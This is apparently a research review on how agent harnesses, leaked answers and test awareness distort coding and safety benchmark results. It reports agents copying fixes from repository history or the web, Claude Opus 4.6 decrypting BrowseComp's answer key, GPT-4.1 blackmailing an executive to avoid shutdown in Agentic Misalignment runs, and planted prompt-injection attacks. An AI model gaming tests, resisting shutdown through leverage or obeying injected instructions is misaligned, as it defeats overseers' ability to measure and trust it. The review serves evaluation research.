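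A harness that replaces source code with a description may hurt an agent's performance much more than one that drops unrelated functions. Sam-Bodden asked a model 45 questions about how pieces of code behave. It answered 27 correctly from the code but only four from a short summary, and a stronger model's summary was no better than a small model's. Removing the code around the parts to be edited did no visible harm. The model fixed 25 of 70 bugs with the surrounding code removed and 19 with whole files, although the shortened version also showed the model where to edit.

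An agent can also miss the answer when it is surrounded by irrelevant output. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared text search with a language server for finding every call to a function. In one project, only 7% of the text matches for `parseAccept` were real calls, and the language server raised the agent's accuracy on that function by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made no difference for `decodeBase64`, where every match was real. The benefit grew almost steadily as the share of false matches rose, though the project supplied only six functions.

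Xu's results also suggest that formatting matters. Agents renaming something across several files always succeeded with text search, but failed three-quarters of the time with a language server that returned only file names and line numbers. Most of that gap disappeared when the server also showed the text of each line and had a complete index, and the agents opened about a fifth as many files. Because Xu changed the format and the index together, the format may explain only part of the improvement.

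### Readings that go out of date

An output stays in the agent's history after it stops being true. In *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, Rapoport (2026) tested how agents handle this, in work for a company that sells security software for agents. An agent in Claude Code first read a setting. The experimenters then changed the setting, by editing the file or switching to another branch of the repository, and asked the agent to do a routine job that depended on it. Each model attempted each job 12 times.

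| Runs in which the agent acted on the old value, out of 12 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left authentication off in the new settings | 10 | 10 |
| Wrote a withdrawn password-like key into a script | 0 | 12 |
| Used an old database address | 11 | 1 |
| Cleared the live database instead of the test one | 10 | 5 |

In matched runs without the change, no agent wrote a wrong value. Claude Code warns an agent that tries to overwrite a file that has changed since the agent last read it, but not an agent that copies an old value into a different file. Sonnet 5 avoided the mistake with the key because it never wrote the key down. In eight runs, its script looked the key up when it ran, and in the other four it wrote no script. Opus 5 restored the database in all five runs where it had cleared it, but it could do so only because the data was a file under version control. An evaluation could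 create the same problem by accident if two agents shared a machine.

Times printed in the output are a smaller but very common disturbance. A test program may print how long it took, and many logs put a time on each line, so running the same command again returns slightly different text. The model could then choose a different next step even if everything else were identical. No controlled results appear to exist on how often this changes the outcome of tasks unrelated to time. For decisions that depend on elapsed time, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* compared models with and without time stamps on their messages. Most models did only slightly better than chance without time stamps, and adding them improved results modestly, to at most around 65% alignment with human judgement.

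### Instruction files

More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file such as AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. The harness usually adds this file to the prompt, so two evaluators with the same model, harness and task can get different results if only one of them keeps the file in the repository.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They ran each task without the file, with the developers' file, and with one the agent had generated. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. They used four pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each pairing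 attempted every task once in each condition.

Generated files lowered the average pass rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on the new benchmark (p = 0.37). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21), with an implied 95% interval of roughly −1 to +6 points, so a worthwhile gain is still possible. The developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this difference would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons. The evidence on cost is stronger. Generated files made the agents take more steps in every setting and raised the cost by 20% on one benchmark and 23% on the other.

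The agents followed the instruction files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more of the repository. But the project overviews in most of the generated files didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini spent extra steps searching for the instruction file and reading it, although the text was already in its prompt.

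Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared agents given no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of pages to consult when needed. The experiment used 17 tasks from three repositories, with three attempts per task in each condition, for 288 graded runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 24, 25 and 25 of its 45 attempts in the three conditions. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51.

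This null result is weak evidence that the files don't help. Khatri's simulation shows that the experiment would have detected a true effect of 15 points only 13% of the time, and one of 30 points 57% of the time. Detecting 10 points reliably would take between 120 and 200 tasks. Effects are hard to detect partly because each agent either always passed or always failed most tasks, whatever the condition. Only a few tasks had outcomes that could easily change, and these tasks differed between the two agents. In the simulation, ten attempts at each task instead of three raised the chance of detecting 15 points to 58%, which is still too low but a large improvement, although Khatri argues that repeating the same tasks more often barely helps.

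Khatri's analysis of the failures is more informative. In four near misses, the agent failed because it misjudged the design or made a coding mistake, not because it lacked a fact that the file could have supplied. The file seemed to change how one agent worked. One repository's file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about 10 minutes sooner. With so few tasks, though, this could be due to chance.

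Even hostile instructions may have little effect on average. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) found that a malicious file of saved notes had only a small effect on the security of agents' code, and the effect wasn't consistent across agents.

### When a task leaves a choice open

The results for `uv` show how text can change an agent's behaviour completely and leave the pass rate where it was. The task allowed several ways to install packages, the file settled which one the agent used, and the tests passed or failed regardless. The effect of a piece of text on a score is roughly

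change in score ≈ s × Δp × v

where *s* is the share of tasks that leave some choice open, Δ*p* is how far the text shifts the probability of one option, and *v* is how much the grader's score depends on that option. Suppose half of the tasks don't mention login checks, and a folder called `poc` makes an agent 20 points less likely to add them. A grader that fails every application without login checks will record a drop of 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 10 points. A grader that only tests whether the application works will record no change.

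For a bug report with a precise description and a fixed set of tests, *s* and *v* are both likely to be small, so a folder name probably won't change a SWE-bench score much, though text that gives away the fix, such as a later commit message, could. In Microsoft's cloud test, both were as large as possible, because the prompt named no provider and the evaluators were measuring the choice of provider. Tests of security, coding style and preferred tools are also sensitive to such details, as is any test that begins with a request as vague as "build a REST API".

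In their second experiment, Sun and colleagues removed part of a function from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write the missing code. The description didn't mention the safety check that the code needed, and similar code elsewhere in the project either had such a check or lacked it. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it, as did a general request for secure code, but neither closed it for any agent.

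## When the test environment contains the answer

A later commit message may describe the exact repair the agent is supposed to work out. Most coding benchmarks carry this risk because of how developers build them. To turn the `parse_price` bug into a task, a benchmark's developers find the commit in which the project's programmers fixed it, restore the files to the version just before, and use the programmers' own tests as the grader. This ensures the task has a solution, but it also means somebody has already written that solution down, usually in public.

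An agent can find the fix in several places. Programmers record their work with Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit. Restoring the old files doesn't delete later commits, so the fix may still be in a hidden folder next to the broken code. It is also on GitHub, both in the discussion where the project accepted the change and, usually, in the current code. AgentSeal, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, found about 75% of the reference fixes in the projects' main public versions. For 148 tasks, the code of the hidden tests was public too. Sometimes the bug report reveals the fix. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues (2024) found leaked solutions in about a third of one agent's apparent successes on the original SWE-bench.

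### Looking up an answer and remembering one

A model may also reproduce a fix from its training data. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the benchmark's tasks. In one task from the Django project, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

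Preventing a model from remembering a fix and preventing an agent from looking it up require different remedies. Deleting a project's later history doesn't affect what a model remembers. Choosing bugs that programmers fixed after the model's training ended rules out memory, but an agent can still find the fix during the test. SWE-bench Pro's developers designed it to resist memorisation, but its containers included the projects' later history. OpenAI had at first recommended the benchmark, partly because OpenAI's models seemed to remember less of it.

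Looking up a fix is easier to prove than remembering one, because the transcript shows the agent opening the page or the commit, while a remembered fix can look just like an original one.

### The 2025 leak in SWE-bench Verified

In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that agents working on SWE-bench Verified could see the fixes. The containers held each project's files as they were before the repair, but the project's history still included later commits, which agents could view with ordinary commands. Transcripts showed agents doing this. One, working on an old version of the testing tool pytest, noticed that later versions had already fixed the bug and set out to apply the same change.

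The benchmark's maintainers called it a classic bug. They had written code to remove the later history and believed it worked. They said only recent models had begun to use the loophole, and only in a small fraction of attempts. This was probably right for the models of the time, but it was little more than an impression, because the first search of the transcripts was quick and nobody yet had an automatic way to check the rest.

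The maintainers then released new containers without the later commits. In November 2025, SWE-bench published a check of how often submitted solutions contained the real fix word for word. Submissions to SWE-bench Verified did so on 6.7% of tasks on average and 13% at most, excluding one submission with a faulty file. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the check would miss an agent that copied a fix and renamed one variable. It would also count short fixes that any two programmers might write identically.

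### Cursor's audit

The repair didn't reach everyone who had already downloaded the old containers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor and was still using older copies. Cursor had another model read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 attempting all of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks at maximum reasoning effort. The auditing model saw each task and transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than derived it. In 57% of all attempts, the agent had found the accepted change or the repaired file on the web, and in 9% it had found the fix in the project's history.

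Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter setup. It replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access, except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The 63% figure is a poor measure of how much the score was inflated. If Opus 4.8 couldn't have solved any of those tasks without the fix, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of them on its own, though perhaps sometimes from memory.

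The restrictions may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation or older commits that explain the code. But Opus 4.6 lost less than one point under the same rules, which suggests that losing this help has little effect on scores, at least for that model.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its Composer model competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Cursor also tested Composer and reported that it had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Jain doesn't say how often the auditor was wrong, but the drops in score don't depend on the auditor.

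### Project history without the web

Cursor closed both routes at once, so we can't tell from its results how much each one contributed. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services isolated the effect of the commit history. They ran SWE-bench Pro in their own harness with the internet switched off, and compared the public containers with cleaned copies that had the same files but no later commits. The table shows the models whose scores fell the most and two whose scores barely changed.

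| Tasks solved (%) | Later history present | Later history removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8 | 43.4 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5 | 50.6 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 56.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0 | 54.5 | −0.5 |

The scores of the other 11 models tested both ways changed by less than 2 points, which could be chance. The first four drops are too large to be chance, since each score in the public containers is an average of five runs.

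Qwen3-Coder Next ranked third of the 17 models in the public containers and last in the cleaned ones. Its developer had published a score of 44.3%, and the model scored more than 13 points higher with Gupta and colleagues' harness in the public containers. The gain disappeared in the cleaned containers because it had come from access to the answers, though a reader who saw only the first comparison would have attributed it to a better harness.

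Gupta and colleagues also told four Qwen models to study a project's history before editing it, which is reasonable advice for a programmer. In the public containers, this instruction raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. Some of the gain may have come from older commits rather than leaked answers, but the experimenters would have had to repeat the instruction in the cleaned containers to find out how much. Even so, an evaluator searching for the highest-scoring harness could easily choose this prompt.

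Other audits disagree about which models use the leak. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, which publishes a rival benchmark, reviewed a sample of SWE-bench Pro attempts and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had read the fix from the project's history in about 25% of its passes, while GPT-5.4 had never done so. But Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 viewed the exact fix and then solved the task in 5.3% of cases, more often than any other proprietary model they checked. Cursor saw almost no drop for Opus 4.6, even though its standard setup also left the web open. Jain notes that prompts affect how often agents try to look up fixes, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping made attempts more common. Whether a model looks up fixes therefore seems to depend on the whole configuration, so evaluators can't safely assume that a model that ignored the leak in one harness will ignore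 it in another.

### Agents with web access

Liu and Han searched the commands from early runs, in which agents had internet access, for signs that the agents had retrieved the published fix. The DeepSeek and Qwen models had done so in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), and in all but two of those the agent went on to edit a file. The Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network, though some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks. Liu and Han discarded every pass rate from these runs, which also led them to block internet access rather than rely on a prompt telling agents to stay offline.

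*GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, had a similar problem. When agents could use the internet on tasks taken from public projects, four of the five configurations retrieved the original source code, and the transcripts that the benchmark's developers inspected showed direct copying.

Question-answering tests have a milder version of the problem. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) examines three search agents made by Perplexity. On about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. In one case, an agent replaced its own answer with the one in the dataset. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%, or roughly half a point on the whole exam. Other sites may leak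 answers too, since scores fell when the agents could see only pages older than the benchmark.

Coding agents probably retrieve answers much more often because a bug report and its repository identify the project, and the project publishes its fixes in a predictable place.

### Different tests under one name

Two labs with different rules for history and internet access are running different tests, even if both call the test SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 has at least three scores on it.

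| Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | Later history | Internet | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, standard setup | Present | Open | 87.1 |
| Cursor, strict setup | Removed | Package downloads only | 73.0 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Present | Closed | 68.5 |

Anthropic reports 69.2% for Opus 4.8, according to R&D World (2026), which also lists 80.3% for the stronger Claude Mythos 5. An evaluator who allowed web access could therefore rank Opus 4.8 well above a better model. The harnesses also differ, so the access rules don't explain every gap between these figures, but they explain most of the 14-point gap between Cursor's two setups.

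The size of the error also depends on how well an agent searches. Suppose an agent solves a share *s* of the tasks by itself. On the tasks it would otherwise fail, it finds the published fix and applies it successfully a share *q* of the time. Then

score with the answers available = s + (1 − s) × q

Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, give an estimate of *q* for each model. These estimates assume that the strict setup removes only the answers.

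| Highest effort setting tested | Standard (%) | Strict (%) | Drop | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 | 13% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 | 27% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the standard score rises by 14.8 points but the strict score rises by 6.0, so about three-fifths of the apparent progress comes from retrieving more answers. The GPT models don't show this trend, and Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14 points in Gupta and colleagues' test even though it was the weakest of the 17 models when tested without the leak. To have a high *q*, a model needs the habit of searching as well as the skill, so newer models won't always have the larger error.

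Answers in the test environment would distort a comparison between two models even if both were equally good at finding them. With *q* at 50%, models that solve 50% and 80% of the tasks unaided would score 75% and 90%, which halves the gap between them. The weaker model gains more because it fails more tasks unaided, and finding the answer only raises its score on those.

The same uncertainty affects claims about progress over time. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models clearly improved a great deal, but the two scores alone can't show how much of the rise came from agents getting better at finding fixes already in the test environment.

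### Closing the leaks

Removing a fix from a project's history takes more than deleting a branch, because the branch's commits aren't deleted immediately. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a setup that removes the fix and everything after it, then checks that no later commit remains before the agent starts. The check stopped 12 attempts. In five others, the agent viewed an older commit that had changed one of the files involved in the fix. Removing later history can't prevent this, because those older commits were already in the project when the bug appeared.

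A stricter remedy is to replace the whole history with a single commit, as Cursor did. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same approach for tests in which agents repair security flaws. When the experimenters left the history in place for one flaw, the agent searched for the original fix and found a commit with the exact change it needed. But deleting the whole history also deprives agents of older commits, which often explain why a line of code exists. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI instead blocks the network and removes only the history that came after the original bug report.

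Evaluators who can't alter the environment can penalise lookups afterwards. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), agents may not retrieve web pages or inspect the project's history. Where the harness can't enforce the ban on inspecting history, a pass counts as a failure if the transcript contains a forbidden command. This rule is simple to apply, but it also fails an agent that viewed an old commit for a good reason and then fixed the bug itself. Blocking the web also keeps agents from seeing the linked pages or images that some bug reports rely on.

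The amount of internet access a benchmark should allow can change as models do. Senior SWE-Bench originally allowed internet use because setting up the software was part of the test, and fewer than 1% of early attempts showed signs of abuse. Claude Fable 5 then showed far more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and agents that recognised this tended to look for existing solutions. The benchmark now allows access only to approved sites (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*). Its leaderboard also excludes the 12 of 100 tasks on which at least one agent had successfully exploited a leak. This removes the inflated passes, but the remaining tasks may be easier or harder on average, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

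### When looking up the fix is good work

A programmer who finds that a later release has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix. Writing a new one would waste time and might introduce mistakes that the project's reviewers had already caught. An employer would want an agent to search for existing fixes too, and Jain accepts that broad access can be appropriate in some tests.

Whether looking up the fix invalidates a result depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Retrieval is a valid way for an agent to close issues in public projects with the tools a programmer normally has, but it doesn't show that the agent can work out a repair from a bug report, because it replaces that task with an easier one.

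Buyers can combine the two kinds of score. If a share *r* of their bugs already have a published fix, a rough estimate of the agent's success on their work is

r × score with access + (1 − r) × score without access

If one in ten of a company's bugs has a public fix, Cursor's SWE-bench Pro figures imply scores of 74.4% for Opus 4.8 and 56.1% for Composer 2.5, close to their strict scores, which are measured without access to public fixes. The standard scores would apply only if every bug had a public fix, as every bug in the benchmark does. A team that mostly copies repairs from newer versions of public software into older ones may come close to that. For a safety evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem nobody has solved before, only the strict score is relevant, because no public fix exists.

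## Whether findings about agent behaviour hold in another harness

Safety researchers also use agent tests to study whether an agent refuses harmful requests, deceives its user, breaks rules or leaks private data. They often report the result as a fact about the model, but it can depend heavily on the harness. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a harness and then in five harnesses built for scientific work. They counted a request as answered if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful reply. GPT-5.2 answered 2% of the requests without a harness, 72% in one harness and between 2% and 24% in the other four.

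The difference between 2% and 72% is 35 requests out of 50, far too many for chance. But the same harness added 46 points for GPT-5.5, 18 for GPT-5.6-Luna and none for GPT-6-Luna. It would therefore be wrong to call GPT-5.2 safe because of the 2%, or to say that this harness makes models unsafe in general. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of the harness is responsible. Other copies of GPT-5.5 judged the replies, and no chemist checked whether the harmful ones were correct.

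### One model in several harnesses

An agent can look safe because it refuses a lot, so a good test also includes legitimate work. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 sets of matched tasks. Each set includes a request that looks risky but that the user has authorised, and one that looks routine but leads to a forbidden action.

| | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed (%) | Routine-looking forbidden actions avoided (%) |
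|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no product harness | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no product harness | 55.9 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's harness | 45.6 | 94.3 |

Codex made almost no difference. OpenClaw, which pushes the model to keep using tools until it finishes, raised GPT-5.5's legitimate work by 8 points with no visible loss of safety. DeepSeek's harness made its model more cautious about everything, including legitimate work, which would look like a pure improvement to a reader who saw only the right-hand column.

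Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of the harness and the model in *ActBench*. They planted hostile instructions in the material an agent reads during 300 ordinary office tasks, then checked whether the agent did something forbidden, such as revealing a credential. Attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded between 73.7% and 94.4% of the time, depending on which of six harnesses it ran in. Across 15 models run in OpenClaw, the success rate ranged from 10.1% to 94.4%.

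The model clearly matters more than the harness here, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most vulnerable of the 15 models, so its rates were close together near the top of the scale. The range between models falls from 4.1 to 2.8 times the range between harnesses when measured in log-odds, which spread out that end of the scale. After also adjusting for the comparison of 15 models with only six harnesses, the effect of the model is about twice that of the harness.

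Models can also rank differently in another harness. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), which covers 14 pairings of model and harness, GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. Changing the harness also raised one model's attack success rate more than fourfold.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that the harness affects the safety of stronger coding models more than that of weaker ones. For example, Qwen3.8-Max did much less harm in Pi than in OpenCode, although it was about equally competent in both. GPT-6-Luna's steadiness might suggest the opposite pattern. Weaker models may vary less because they do harm on the same tasks in every harness.

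Some of the evidence cited on this question is weaker. *HarnessSafe* (2026) compares pairs of models and harnesses, such as GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, so it can't separate the harness's effect from the model's. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports a finding by the security company Lasso that the harness can influence the results of simulated attacks as much as the model does. Without the underlying data, this is only a claim by a company that sells protection for AI systems.

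### What the tools allow

An agent can't delete a database it has no means of reaching. Suppose it gets far enough to do some harmful act in a share *r* of attempts, and goes through with it in a share *h* of those. Then

harm rate = r × h

Tools, permissions and step limits mostly affect *r*, while claims about the model's character are about *h*. A harness can therefore halve the harm rate without improving the model's character.

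*SABER* (2026) comes close to measuring the two separately. It tests whether coding agents do damage in a project's workspace, and it ran 13 models in three fairly simple harnesses on the same 100 tasks.

| Average over 13 models (%) | ReAct | LangGraph | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not capable of the task | 11.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Safe outcome | 26.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Harm, as a share of all attempts | 62.5 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
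| Published harm rate | 70.5 | 67.8 | 68.0 |

The third row is 100 minus the first two. It matches the published rate almost exactly if that rate excludes attempts in which the agent wasn't capable (62.5 out of 88.7 is 70.5%). On this reading, switching from ReAct to either of the other harnesses cut actual harm by about 10 points, mostly because the agents failed more often. Their willingness to do harm hardly changed. The models also stayed in roughly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 between harnesses.

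These results give the most support to treating safety as a property of the model. But all three harnesses ran in the same containers and probably differ less from one another than Codex does from OpenClaw.

A harness can also make a model look safe by preventing it from doing much. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a multi-turn safety test, GPT-5.3 Codex produced the unsafe result in 23.1% of cases in the benchmark's own harness and 3.8% in the Codex harness, where it also rarely made the harmless changes that users asked for. Claude Haiku 4.5's unsafe rate rose from 20.5% in the benchmark's harness to 24.4% in Claude Code, but the share of harmless changes it completed also rose, from 65.0% to 70.9%. Part of the increase in unsafe results may therefore be due to the model making more changes overall.

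The harness has most control over private data, because it determines what goes into the agent's memory and what is copied into the prompt. Yao, Liu and colleagues scored how fully each kind of attack succeeded, from 0 to 1. Depending on the harness, attacks that planted false memories scored between 0.24 and 0.98, and attacks that exposed credentials scored between 0.40 and 0.97. Attacks through deceptive tool calls scored at least 0.91 in all six harnesses.

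Findings also depend on permission settings. *HarnessSafe* ran each harness with the most permissive settings that work without a human present. These settings suit an automated test, but the results are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when a user leaves the approval prompts on.

### A changed question or a faulty score

Sometimes a harness changes the question the model receives, and the safety score changes with it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports scores for 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two of the three harnesses lowered the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which splits each question into parts for separate copies of the model and then combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

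The splitting usually removed the multiple-choice options, so most of the copies answered an open question. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open answers can by itself change a safety score by 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. The 7.3-point drop is therefore hard to interpret as worse conduct. On the sycophancy test, the same harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, differences that an average over models would hide.

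Gringras also calculates that the harness explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A harness effect can be large enough to matter and still explain this little, because with single pass/fail answers, most of the variance is between individual answers. Even a 7.3-point drop in one of four conditions accounts for only about half a percent.

The scoring can also be at fault. Prism, a 2026 research tool, has Claude Code plan and run experiments that change a feature of an evaluation and keep the rest the same. One Prism investigation examined Agentic Misalignment, a well-known test in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The test measures how often the model resorts to blackmail.

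One experiment tested a line telling the model that nobody would see its reasoning. Prism changed the line to say that the reasoning would be observed, and ran GPT-4.1 80 times with each version. In another experiment, Prism removed three instructions together and ran each version 50 times. Two of the instructions encouraged the model to act independently, and the third told it to consider its own survival. Prism then checked the emails with separate classifiers.

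| GPT-4.1, % of runs | Test's own blackmail score | Secret used on the executive directly | Secret used in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning described as private | 85 | 81 | 94 |
| Reasoning described as observed | 60 | 55 | 86 |
| Original instructions | 78 | 74 | 96 |
| Three instructions removed | 26 | 26 | 90 |

With three instructions removed, GPT-4.1 used the secret almost as often as before, but now tended to pass it to a sympathetic colleague who could put pressure on the executive. The test recorded two-thirds less blackmail because it counts only emails to the executive, and only if the reply contains the word "blackmail" or "leverage". A developer who tuned a prompt to lower this score could end up with a model whose blackmail was just harder to detect.

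Neither fall in the last column is statistically significant, but with so few runs, a true fall of about 15 points is possible in both cases. In an early run of the investigation, removing the instruction about survival seemed to reduce Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to shutdown from 88% to 55%. With a more reliable classifier and more runs, the fall was only from 78% to 75%.

### Signs that the situation is a test

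A model may behave differently if something in the prompt or the environment suggests that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The simplest way to study this is to tell the model it is being tested. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes 16,000 runs on eight models. In some runs, a note in the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. With the note, Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate for harmful requests was 34 points lower, while Qwen3-235B's was 22 points higher.

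The author at first attributed the 22 points to Qwen saying in its reasoning that it was being tested. A new sample, with the analysis fixed in advance, didn't support this. The note still had an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. In two later samples Qwen refused 5 to 6 points more often and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 6 to 7 points less often. Those samples included milder prompts, which may explain some of the shrinkage. The effects may also have shrunk because the most extreme results among eight models tend to be smaller when measured again. In the last sample the other four models showed no clear response to the note, and GPT-5.5's refusal rate didn't change (with an interval of plus or minus 6 points).

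These results don't support the common assumption that models behave better when they know someone is watching. They also suggest that searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is a poor way to detect the effect, because on the prompts behind the first result neither model made any. (The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, but the author has released the data.)

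The same post reports that six models refused prompts that people had labelled as evaluations 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often than prompts labelled as ordinary use. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups contain different requests and more of the evaluation prompts may warrant refusal.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. They started from Petri, a testing system in which a second model plays the user and invents the output of every tool. Because these invented outputs can be unconvincing, they built a version that copies Claude Code's tools and context management. In the same sabotage scenarios, the models they compared less often mentioned that they might be in a test when run in the new version. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two versions,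 it picked the one from the original Petri as more test-like 74% of the time.

On everyday coding tasks, models could barely distinguish AISI's simulation from its staff's real use of Claude Code. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, because a request to alter an AI company's own model is suspicious in itself. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task, and a better harness can reduce only the first kind. Suspicion caused by the task may not be a flaw, since a model would presumably be suspicious of the same task in real work.

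The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automatic grader flagged a few attempts, but every one that a person reviewed was a false alarm. The result is encouraging, though a model might have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Claude Opus 4.6 went further on BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. It realised it was being evaluated, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that a better cheating detector flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent version. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had 11 flagged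 solutions and got five right on the rerun.

Anthropic's count covers every unintended route to an answer, so some of the 11 cases may not have involved recognising the test. These cases are trivial for a capability score but more important as a finding about conduct. That conduct depended on the model's tools as well as its suspicion that it was being tested, because a model without web access could have recognised BrowseComp but done very little with that knowledge.

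### Artefacts or dispositions

A sceptic can argue that a blackmail rate measured in one invented inbox applies only to that inbox. The scenario gives the model a secret and a motive, and the prompt encourages it to act alone. Plenty of evidence supports this view. GPT-5.2 went from 2% to 72% when only the harness changed, the safest model in one harness was not the safest in another, and some jailbreaks fail when the date in the prompt changes.

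Every disposition needs circumstances to bring it out, so someone who steals only from unattended tills is still a thief. A model with millions of users will meet some of the circumstances that bring out its harmful behaviour. GPT-4.1 used the executive's secret in at least 86% of runs in every row of the Prism table, while four Claude models given the original prompt never blackmailed anyone in 20 runs each. The prompt can't explain that difference, although the Claude models may have been better at recognising a famous test.

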